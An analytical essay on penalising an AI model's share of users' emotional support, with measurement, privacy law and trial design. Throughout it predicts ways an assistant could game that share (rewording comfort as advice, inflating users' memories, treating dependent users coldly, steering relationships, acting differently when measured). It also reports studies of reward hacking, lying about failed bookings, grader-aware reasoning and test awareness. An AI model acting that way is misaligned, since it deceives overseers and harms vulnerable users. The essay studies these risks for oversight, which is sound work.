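AI companies already study emotional conversations in bulk. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9 percent of conversations on Claude.ai were "affective", meaning that people were looking for things like interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling or companionship. The rough estimate of 3 percent that Shi and colleagues cite is based partly on this figure.

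Anthropic used a tool called Clio. A language model writes a short description of each conversation and is instructed to leave out identifying details. Clio then groups similar descriptions and discards small groups. A second model summarizes each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for private information. Staff can study the patterns without reading the conversations. From about 4.5 million conversations in April 2025, Anthropic removed those that mainly produced content, such as cover letters or social media posts, and ended up with 131,484 affective conversations.

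Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that Claude's labels for the type of conversation agreed with those of three people 84.3 percent of the time, in a check of 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. A developer could use such a method to estimate how common comforting conversations are, but would have to exclude coaching and advice from the total. The estimate would miss comfort that Claude gave in passing during another task, such as polishing a cover letter.

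The method can't show how those conversations are distributed among people. The sample averaged no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any category. Anthropic gives this figure to show that a few heavy users did not drive the results, but it also means that Ben's eight conversations would usually appear as one, if they appeared at all. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not analyze individual users and had no data over time, so it could not properly study emotional dependency. It found that people's language became slightly more positive during these conversations, but cautions that this may not reflect lasting benefits.

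A later study has the same limit. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* covers Anthropic's analysis of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The analysis found signs of emotional attachment in 1 in 1,200 conversations and signs of reliance or dependency in 1 in 2,500, or about 600 conversations. Those could have come from 600 people with one conversation each or from 60 people with ten each, which would raise quite different concerns about dependency.

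Clio is deliberately designed not to study individuals, and Anthropic promises in its explanation for users that the tool never analyzes any specific person's behavior. Clio also covers only conversations with Claude, so it can help estimate the numerator for a whole population but not *H*.

Outside researchers can now use the method too. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three research institutions, including groups at Stanford and Oxford, ran their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights (*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). Such a group could combine the aggregate figures with a separate survey of human support and publish a pooled share that didn't depend on the company's own account.

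Aggregation does not guarantee privacy, however. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and found that summaries of this kind can leak private details, although Anthropic's own audit did not identify any users. *Urania* (2025) proposes a way to produce similar summaries with a formal guarantee of differential privacy.

### Data-protection rules

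Legal protection depends heavily on where the user lives. The United States has no general federal privacy law. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a patchwork of state laws, of which California's is the most comprehensive, and finds that all six American developers it examined train on users' chats by default. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) adds that the confidentiality rules for medical records don't cover what people tell a chatbot, and that courts can order a company to hand over the conversations. Even if a developer compiled a list of Ana's confidants with good intentions, it could therefore end up as evidence in her sister's divorce.

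The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter. It protects any identifiable person, so it covers Ana's sister as well as Ana. A company needs a legal basis to use personal data and may collect only what its purpose requires. Using details about health or sexual orientation, which often come up in conversations about personal troubles, requires explicit consent or another specific exception. China's rules on human-like AI also generally require separate consent before a provider trains on sensitive conversations.

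The European rules don't apply to information that is truly anonymous. A developer that stored Ben's monthly count under his account name would be holding personal data about him. If it kept only the total number of "yes" answers from 10,000 phones, each with a one-in-four chance of reversing its answer, it probably would not be.

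## How could the measured share fall while reliance stays the same?

The assistant's measured share of Ben's support could fall from 80 to 45 percent in a month even if nothing in his life changed. He still turns to the assistant for comfort eight times and gets support from his brother twice. As in any month, he also swaps a few brief messages with other people, such as a colleague who asks how the move went. This month the assistant remarks that it's good to have people looking out for him, and when he fills in the survey, he counts four of those messages as supportive conversations. The software that sorts his chats also labels three of the eight comforting ones as information, because the assistant gave comfort in the form of tips.

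The table shows the effect, with a threshold of 50 percent and a *λ* of 5 as before.

| | With the assistant | With people | Share | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 8 | 2 | 80% | 1.5 |
| Four brief messages count as support | 8 | 6 | 57% | 0.4 |
| Three episodes also count as information | 5 | 6 | 45% | 0 |

Ben still talks to the assistant eight times a month, so to bring the share down to 45 percent honestly, he would need almost ten supportive conversations a month with people, but he has two. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, defines dependence by what has become secondary to the chatbot, not simply by how often someone uses it. It quotes a user who woke up, found the site unavailable, and had a panic attack. By that standard, the recount doesn't make Ben any less dependent.

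The same errors would not improve the optimizer's score for Ana, because the assistant's 20 percent share of her support is already below the threshold. The incentive to game the measured share exists only for users like Ben, and accuracy matters most for them.

No known experiment has shown a system gaming a support share. The routes below are predictions based on how the fraction works and on what has happened when developers optimized other scores.

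### Comfort that the numerator misses

To count supportive episodes, a developer needs a classifier to identify which of Ben's chats contain emotional support. An assistant that sounds less comforting will get a lower count, even if Ben feels just as comforted. Suppose he writes on a Sunday evening that he dreads the week. The assistant used to answer that this sounded lonely. Now it offers a plan for Sunday evenings, built around everything he has told it about his job, and asks him to report back tomorrow. A one-sentence summary of the chat would probably describe a request for planning advice, even though Ben feels understood and comes back on Monday.

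If Ben wanted a plan and got his comfort elsewhere, the change would be real. It is gaming only if he still gets as much reassurance from the assistant as before, and that may not be clear from the text of the chat.

People can come to depend on advice. Nguyen and colleagues describe a participant who talked repeatedly to a chatbot called Psychologist about a girl he liked and came to rely on it for further guidance. The script for a dependent user in *CoMPASS* has the user ask "What should I do?" rather than "What are my options?", and later present a life increasingly organized around the chatbot's guidance. The script doesn't require the chatbot to offer comfort. In its summary of the four-week ChatGPT trial, OpenAI reports that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. This is weak evidence because the assigned topic had no significant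 effect overall, but it gives no reason to think that less personal conversations make people less dependent.

A company could also split the numerator among several products or personas. Suppose it launches a journaling app, a bedtime companion and a life coach alongside the assistant, all running on the same model, and calculates a share for each. If Ben has two of his eight conversations with each of the four, every product's share is 2/(2 + 2), or 50 percent, and none incurs a penalty, even though Ben still takes eight of his ten troubles to the same model. The company may have launched the products for ordinary commercial reasons.

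The share could also fall if the assistant behaves differently only during the measurement period. Suppose the developer counts conversations only in the last week of each month, to match a survey question about the past seven days. Ben typically has two supportive conversations a week with the assistant, and in the measured week he also has a call with his brother, so the assistant's share is 67 percent. If the assistant is brisk that week, he might give up after one conversation, and the share would be 50 percent. The assistant could be as warm as ever for the rest of the month, and Ben could rely on it as much as before.

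### Human support that never happened

The figure for *H* depends on what Ben remembers, and every few days the assistant talks to him about the people in his life. It could tell him that his colleague "really showed up" for him when she had only asked about the boxes in his hallway. Putting the survey in a separate form would not prevent this, because the conversation would already have influenced what he remembers.

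Reminders can also make the survey more accurate. If Ana has forgotten two of her 20 conversations with people, an assistant that mentions them corrects the estimate. But an assistant optimized to lower its measured share gains as much from persuading her that a trivial exchange was supportive as from reminding her of a supportive conversation she forgot.

The assistant could also prompt real but trivial exchanges. It might suggest that Ben send his brother a joke every morning, and his brother might reply with a laughing face. If Ben's phone counted each of 30 such exchanges as support, the assistant's share would drop to 8/40, or 20 percent. Small messages keep friendships alive, and an old friend who gets a birthday greeting may well call. But the greeting alone would count in full, so optimizing the measured share would do little to encourage the assistant to help Ben turn it into a conversation.

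AI-drafted replies make it unclear whether support came from a person or an AI. Suppose Ben texts his brother after an awful day, and his brother, who is in a meeting, has an AI write a kind reply and sends it. Ben would count this as support from his brother, and he would be partly right, since his brother chose to send it. Counting it as human support would lower the assistant's share to 8/11, or 73 percent. If the same assistant wrote the reply and it counted as the assistant's support, the share would rise to 9/11, or 82 percent. A company could lower its measured share for millions of users by adding a button that writes sympathetic replies, even if people listened to each other no more than before.

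### Losing the users with the highest shares

Suppose Ben mentions the monthly survey, and the assistant tells him that it is optional and he should answer only if he feels up to it. This is true and sounds considerate, but it makes him less likely to answer. If training uses the ordinary reward when a user doesn't answer, as suggested earlier, the assistant avoids its 1.5-point penalty whenever Ben skips the survey.

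The average share can also fall because users leave. Suppose 100 users like Ana and 100 like Ben have an average share of 50 percent. If 50 of the users like Ben move to a rival's companion app, the average among the remaining users falls to 40 percent. Those 50 may confide in the new app as often as they confided in the assistant. The company could cause this unintentionally, for instance by changing a personality those users were attached to.

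### Real changes that harm the user

An assistant can also lower the share by leaving the user with less support. Suppose a woman confides in the assistant eight times a month and in a neighbor once, which gives a share of 89 percent. If the assistant treats her coldly until she confides in it only once a month, the share will fall to 50 percent. That figure is accurate, but she now has seven fewer comforting conversations a month and still confides in the neighbor only once.

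An assistant could raise the number of supportive conversations someone has with people by steering their relationships. It might encourage a woman to stay with a controlling partner because he comforts her after each quarrel, or press a shy man to confide in colleagues who gossip. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people's relationships with AI companions, describes influence in the opposite direction. One participant's parents did not support her going to a concert, and her companion said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A penalty on the share could discourage remarks that turn people against their parents, but it could also reward telling her that her parents were right if that got her to confide in them more.

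More accurate counts would reveal inflated memories and relabeled comfort, but they would not prevent either of these harms, which come from rewarding a lower share regardless of how it comes about.

### Does the assistant have to be scheming?

Most of the ways the measured share could fall while reliance stays the same don't require a scheming model. A scheming model pursues aims that its developers don't share and hides this from them, for instance by behaving well only when it expects someone to check. Even without scheming, if some comforting replies happen to take the form of tips and the classifier misses them, training will favor tips, even if the model has no information about the classifier.

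| Route | Could ordinary selection produce it? |
|---|---|
| Comfort reworded as advice | Yes |
| Support divided among products or personas | Yes, through the company's choices |
| Less warmth just before a survey | Yes, if the chats reveal when the survey is due |
| Exaggerated memories of human contact | Yes |
| Trivial messages | Yes |
| AI-drafted replies counted as human support | Yes, through product design |
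| Dependent users skipping the survey or leaving | Yes |
| Cold treatment, or steering relationships | Yes |

Timing is the doubtful case. If the date or a reminder about the survey appears in the chat, training can link that cue to the penalty. If neither appears, the model would have to work out the survey schedule itself and act on it. A scheming model could do that, and could also choose a different route for each user and stop when it suspected an auditor was reading.

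Ordinary selection would probably produce some dishonest ways of lowering the measured share before the honest one, because a classifier can score a reworded reply immediately, while Ben may need months to make a new friend.

### When Meta rewarded hearts

Meta found this kind of gaming in a chatbot with real users, who can put a heart on replies they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as part of the reward for a version of Llama, Meta's language model. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later.

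In a test on live traffic, the version trained hardest on this reward received 28 percent more hearts than the baseline. It also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, sometimes in reply after reply. The proportion of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. This happened because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

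Before Meta trained on them, hearts were a reasonable sign of satisfaction. A support share might similarly track reliance among today's users until a developer trains on the share. The weight on the reward mattered, though. With a third of the weight, hearts rose by 9.7 percent and "bye" became more common, but the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. A small *λ* might also limit gaming, but it would give the assistant less reason to help Ben find other people to talk to.

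### What followed the 2024 feedback experiment

The experiment by Williams and colleagues is a more relevant warning for people like Ben. In it, a model learned to identify the 2 percent of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice. A share penalty with a threshold would also reward a model for treating a minority of users differently.

Williams and colleagues also tried to stop the gaming. In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Simulated users tended to mark it down for admitting this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then filtered out of the training data any conversations in which another model judged the behavior harmful. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A developer who filtered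 out cold replies to Ben might similarly end up with an assistant that gives him a list of tips in a warm tone.

The harmful behavior was hard to detect with standard tests. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on tests of flattery and toxicity as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

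Most of the simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, the process was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could learn to game a score that covers months.

Later evidence suggests that the basic problem extends beyond that experiment. The flattering GPT-4o update described earlier reached real users. OpenAI says its offline tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release tracked flattery.

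El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But training on approval doesn't always make a model less honest. Under one training method, disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for one model and fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for the other.

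### Models that reason about their graders

The models in those experiments could have gamed their scores without any idea of how the scoring worked. Some newer models do reason about it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that during part of o3's training, before any safety training, the model's written reasoning turned increasingly to how someone might grade or monitor its work. On one task it speculated about hidden tests that would run after it submitted its answer. In tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend, the proportion of samples in which it remarked that this might be such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. This kind of reasoning is much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03 percent of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

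A model can reason about its grader without acting on that reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether beliefs about a grader change what a model does. They trained copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

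| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of o3 was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. If such a model learned from a company's published methods that a classifier counts sympathetic phrases, it might drop the phrases and keep Ben just as dependent. This is speculative, because the tests involved coding and honesty, and neither version had been through safety training.

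Safety training seems to reduce scheming, though it is hard to be sure how much. OpenAI trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting, and covert actions in its tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. OpenAI cautions that models are also getting better at recognizing tests, which may account for some of the improvement.

The same uncertainty affects newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test 9.6 percent of the time across more than 54,000 coding tasks in a simulation, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior, and its advantage remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown this awareness. Awareness of a test therefore doesn't prove that a model is gaming it, but it makes good scores harder to interpret.

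### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has tried to optimize a proxy for human connection. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that its News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the scoring system, based on internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or message 30. Facebook multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

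Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds and improve well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. The documents show that the company also worried that people were commenting and posting less. Fortune (2018) remarked that Facebook would get to define what "meaningful" meant. A developer that penalized the support share would have similar freedom to define what counts as a supportive conversation.

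The change achieved some of what Facebook wanted. Time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But publishers and political parties discovered that outrage produced comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Facebook's researchers warned that the formula's emphasis on reshared posts was amplifying angry voices, and many users said in surveys that their feeds had become worse.

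The formula could give 30 points to a furious argument or to a message of condolence. A careless count of *H* would similarly give a laughing emoji the same credit as an hour of listening. People outside the company did most of the gaming by posting whatever earned points, and no model had to scheme for this to happen.

Facebook's spokesman disputed the larger charge against the company, saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. The comparison with a support share is imperfect, because Facebook's score rewarded activity on its own product, while the penalty would discourage some use of the assistant. But a company that penalized the share would still want people to keep using its assistant, so it would also have a commercial reason to prefer changes that lowered the measured share without reducing use.

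Facebook knew about the problem but fixed only part of it. In spring 2020, it reduced one of the formula's boosts to reshares for posts about health and civic matters, after tests showed that this limited false content. When staff proposed a wider change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but according to an internal memo he would not launch it if it involved a "material tradeoff" in meaningful social interactions, as measured by the formula the staff were trying to correct.

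## How could one tell whether reliance itself fell?

Reliance concerns what would happen without the assistant, so the most obvious evidence comes from times when companies withdrew or changed a chatbot. Researchers who studied users' online posts afterwards found that some people were badly hurt, but the posts don't show how many had nobody else to turn to. To tell whether a penalty reduced reliance, a developer would have to run an experiment.

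### When companies changed or withdrew a chatbot

In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt now said "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

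*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Reddit forums about Replika. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 (0.13 percent) before the update to 63 (0.65 percent) after it. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321, which means many users were also reacting as dissatisfied customers.

Later Harvard research led by De Freitas compared this change with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the team studied 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts expressing a lost attachment, about 20 percent on the Replika forums and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forums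 also mentioned mental health.

After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days of removing it. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for things like work.

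Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship. Other common reasons were the style and quality of its replies (31 percent), users' rights (29 percent) and the lack of an equivalent alternative (28 percent). The last was mainly a complaint about newer AI models and is weak evidence of whether the writers had friends.

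Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for a pattern across 19 such changes, using about 7 million Reddit posts and comments. After adjusting for trends on unrelated forums, they found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased as soon as the changes took effect. But they included a change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly to it or if users had lost a companion completely, so the results don't show how people respond to updates in general.

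### Why grief online is a poor measure of reliance

People who post about losing a chatbot are a small and unusual group. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, so most of them presumably never posted under the hashtag, and those who didn't might well include people who had lost their only confidant.

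The posts also rarely show whom the writer could have called instead. De Freitas told Boles that his team doesn't know whether the people who reacted most strongly had fewer friends offline. In one of his earlier surveys, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their Replika above a close friend on whether they could count on it when things went wrong. But they rated a close family member higher still, so many presumably had someone else to call.

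Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that reactions to losing a companion also depended on whom users held responsible, whether the ending seemed final and how human they considered the companion. A lack of grief doesn't prove independence either. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 users of Soulmate, the companion app that closed, many of whom tried to recreate their companion on another platform. If Ben succeeded in doing that, he might feel little grief and rely on AI as much as before.

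### What happened when people gave up AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, as a comparison, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and interacted with people in person more often (by 0.18). It also reported slightly more social support. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the trial ended.

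This is stronger evidence of displacement than the trials described earlier, but much of what AI displaced may have been practical help. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in participants' conversations with AI. During the two weeks, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using AI. A penalty on the assistant's share of emotional support would not apply to most of this use.

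The average participant evidently coped without an assistant, but Ben might not. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those who relied on it most would presumably have refused. In written answers at the end, 42 percent of the two-week group described better social interactions, and 9 percent described worse or mixed ones. The study doesn't show whether any of the 9 percent had lost a confidant.

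### A direct test of the penalty

To test the penalty itself, a developer could train two versions of an assistant, one with the penalty and one without, keeping everything else the same. The developer would randomly assign each user one version for, say, six months, without revealing which. Surveyors would then ask both groups questions that had played no part in training and use the answers as the held-out measures.

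Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a shorter experiment of this kind, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of them every weekday for four weeks.

People with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and this sadness grew over the month. Meanwhile, the warmer versions' advantage in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. A developer who measured only engagement would have missed the growing attachment. But even sadness at the end of a conversation doesn't show who else a person could talk to, so a test of reliance needs other questions:

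- If something upset you tonight, whom would you turn to? Whom would you turn to if the assistant was unavailable?
- How many supportive conversations did you have in the past week, with people or with any chatbot?
- How often in the past week did you want to talk about your feelings but have nobody to talk to?
- What did you do the last time the assistant was down?

The second part of the first question comes closest to the definition of reliance, because two people might both turn to the assistant first when one would otherwise call a brother and the other would have nobody. The third question measures unmet need, which shows whether someone who confides in the assistant less often has found other support or is going without.

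Asking people what they did during an outage is more reliable than asking what they would do, but few people need comfort during any one outage. Someone who has eight supportive conversations a month with the assistant has about a 3 percent chance of wanting one during a three-hour outage. Of 435 people like Ben, only about 15 would have needed the assistant while it was down.

A planned one-day pause would affect roughly 100 participants. It seems practical, since 92 percent of the people who finished Zhao and colleagues' one-day condition complied with it. A pause could harm someone who has no other support, so participants should agree to it beforehand and be free to end it at any time. Advance warning might lead some to arrange to see a friend that evening. This would make them seem less reliant than they are, but it should affect both groups about equally.

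### How many people the test needs

Suppose the penalty changes a held-out measure by 0.19 standard deviations, about the size of the effect that flattery had on social satisfaction in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

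*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The last column of the table allows for a fifth of participants dropping out, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group | People to recruit per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 | 219 |
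| 0.19 | 435 | 544 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,963 |

Asking the same questions before the trial would reduce these numbers, because researchers could adjust for differences that already existed. If answers before and after the trial correlated at 0.6, the 435 would fall to about 280.

The choice of participants matters even more. The penalty should have little effect on people like Ana. If only a fifth of participants were like Ben, an effect of 0.19 on them would average 0.038 across the group, and the test would need about 10,900 people per group. A test that recruited people who already get most of their emotional support from the assistant would need far fewer participants.

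Surveyors should also keep following people who stop using the assistant, and count them in their original group. Otherwise, the penalty could look successful just because people like Ben had left. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 14 percent of the two-week group and 26 percent of the one-day group didn't finish.

### How to read the results

The table shows four ways Ben's six months could end. The first column of figures gives the share that training tried to lower. The conversation counts come from the independent survey.

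| Outcome | Share used in training | Monthly conversations with the assistant | Monthly conversations with people | Total | If the assistant was down tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 8 | 2 | 10 | He would wait for it |
| Success | 50% | 6 | 6 | 12 | He would ring his brother |
| Withdrawal | 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 | He would talk to nobody |
| Gaming | 45% | 8 | 2 | 10 | He would wait for it |

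Researchers would look for these patterns by comparing the two groups. A lower AI share with steady or higher total support suggests success, as long as the held-out measures agree. If total support held steady but more people reported having nobody to talk to, some of the new conversations probably gave little comfort.

If the assistant's share and the user's total support both fall, the assistant has withdrawn support that other people did not replace. Random assignment makes it unlikely that users of the penalized assistant just had fewer troubles. But a smaller total isn't always harmful. Someone who sought reassurance ten times a day might be better off seeking it twice. Their unmet need should then stay the same or fall, whereas Ben's would rise if he still wanted to talk.

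If the share used in training fell but the held-out measures didn't change, the likely explanation is gaming. A small real improvement could look similar, so the sizes of the two changes matter. If the share used in training fell by 30 points and the independently measured share fell by 2, most of the apparent improvement wasn't real.

A finding of "no change" also has a margin of error. With 435 people in each group, the margin is about 0.13 standard deviations either way. If the standard deviation of total support were 10 conversations a month, the trial could miss a loss of about one conversation per person per month. The developer should decide before the trial how large a loss would be unacceptable. Otherwise, the developer will be tempted to call any statistically insignificant loss harmless.

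Averages can hide opposite effects on different people. One user might make two friends while a housebound widower loses the only comfort he had. Researchers should report results separately for people who had no human confidants at the start, and recruit enough of them to make the comparison informative.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A floor on total support would make withdrawal less attractive to the optimizer. Let *T* be a user's supportive conversations from all sources and *T*₀ the number in an earlier period. Training could push up

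*R* − *λ* max(0, *S* − *τ*) − *μ* max(0, *T*₀ − *T*)

where *μ* is the cost of each lost conversation. With *λ* at 5 and *τ* at 50 percent, the withdrawal in the table saves the assistant a penalty of 1.5 points but costs Ben six conversations. If *μ* is above 0.25, the assistant loses more than it gains.

The floor requires an accurate count for Ben, which the privacy protections described earlier would hide. It could also train the assistant to keep him talking about his troubles after he has settled into his new town and needs less comfort. And an assistant that persuades him to count trivial messages from other people as support would both lower its share and raise the total. It would be safer to apply the floor to group averages in a trial, as a condition of releasing the model.

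Using several measures makes the result harder to game, especially if they depend on different kinds of evidence. An assistant that exaggerates a colleague's kindness might change both Ben's count of supportive conversations and his answer about whom he would turn to. It would have less influence on what he does during a one-day pause. But using more measures also produces more false alarms. If each of four independent measures has a 5 percent chance of showing harm when there is none, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent.

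Changing some questions in each round would make it harder to tune an assistant to their wording. But it would make results harder to compare across years, and the 2004 General Social Survey showed how much a question's position may matter. Surveyors could keep a few questions fixed and rotate the rest, giving both groups the same set in each round. They would need to test every new question first.

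Independent surveyors could choose the questions and publish the results without the developer's approval. The developer would still have to assign users to the two versions, and a survey firm that wanted another contract might be reluctant to report bad news. Paying the participants need not cost much. Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 for completing the surveys and $5.71 for giving up AI for a day. At those rates, 1,088 participants would cost about $30,000. A six-month trial would need more surveys, and staff would add to the cost.

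A small weight seems to have limited gaming when Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts. But giving the penalty a small weight would probably also make any benefit smaller and harder to detect. Halving the effect from 0.19 to 0.095 would quadruple the number of people needed to detect it, to about 1,740 per group.

### When an audit becomes a target

A developer could also keep the share out of training and use it only to audit finished models or compare versions. No reply would then earn a reward for lowering the number, and the noisy, anonymous answers described earlier would be accurate enough for this purpose. But if a version did badly, staff would have to guess why, change it and run another trial, which could take six more months.

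An audit also creates pressure if a company can't launch a model whose share is too high, because staff will keep revising the model until it passes.

Some of the apparent improvement would be luck. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, each on 435 people. The best would typically seem about 0.09 standard deviations better than the average by chance. Testing the winner on new people would correct this, but it would not reveal gaming, because a version that disguises comfort as advice would get a low share from the new group as well.

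Staff would also learn from each audit which versions pass. If versions that praise users' friends tend to pass, the company will make more of them, whether or not anyone intends to mislead the auditors. Over time, the company would be tuning its product to improve a measure that was originally held out.

Auditors could slow this down by reporting only whether a model passed and by limiting the number of attempts. But a company told only that its model had failed would not know whether the assistant had been cold to isolated users or had done badly by chance. Auditors could also keep one measure that never affects a release. But if it showed that people like Ben still had nowhere else to turn, regulators or the company would want to act on it, and it would become another test to pass.
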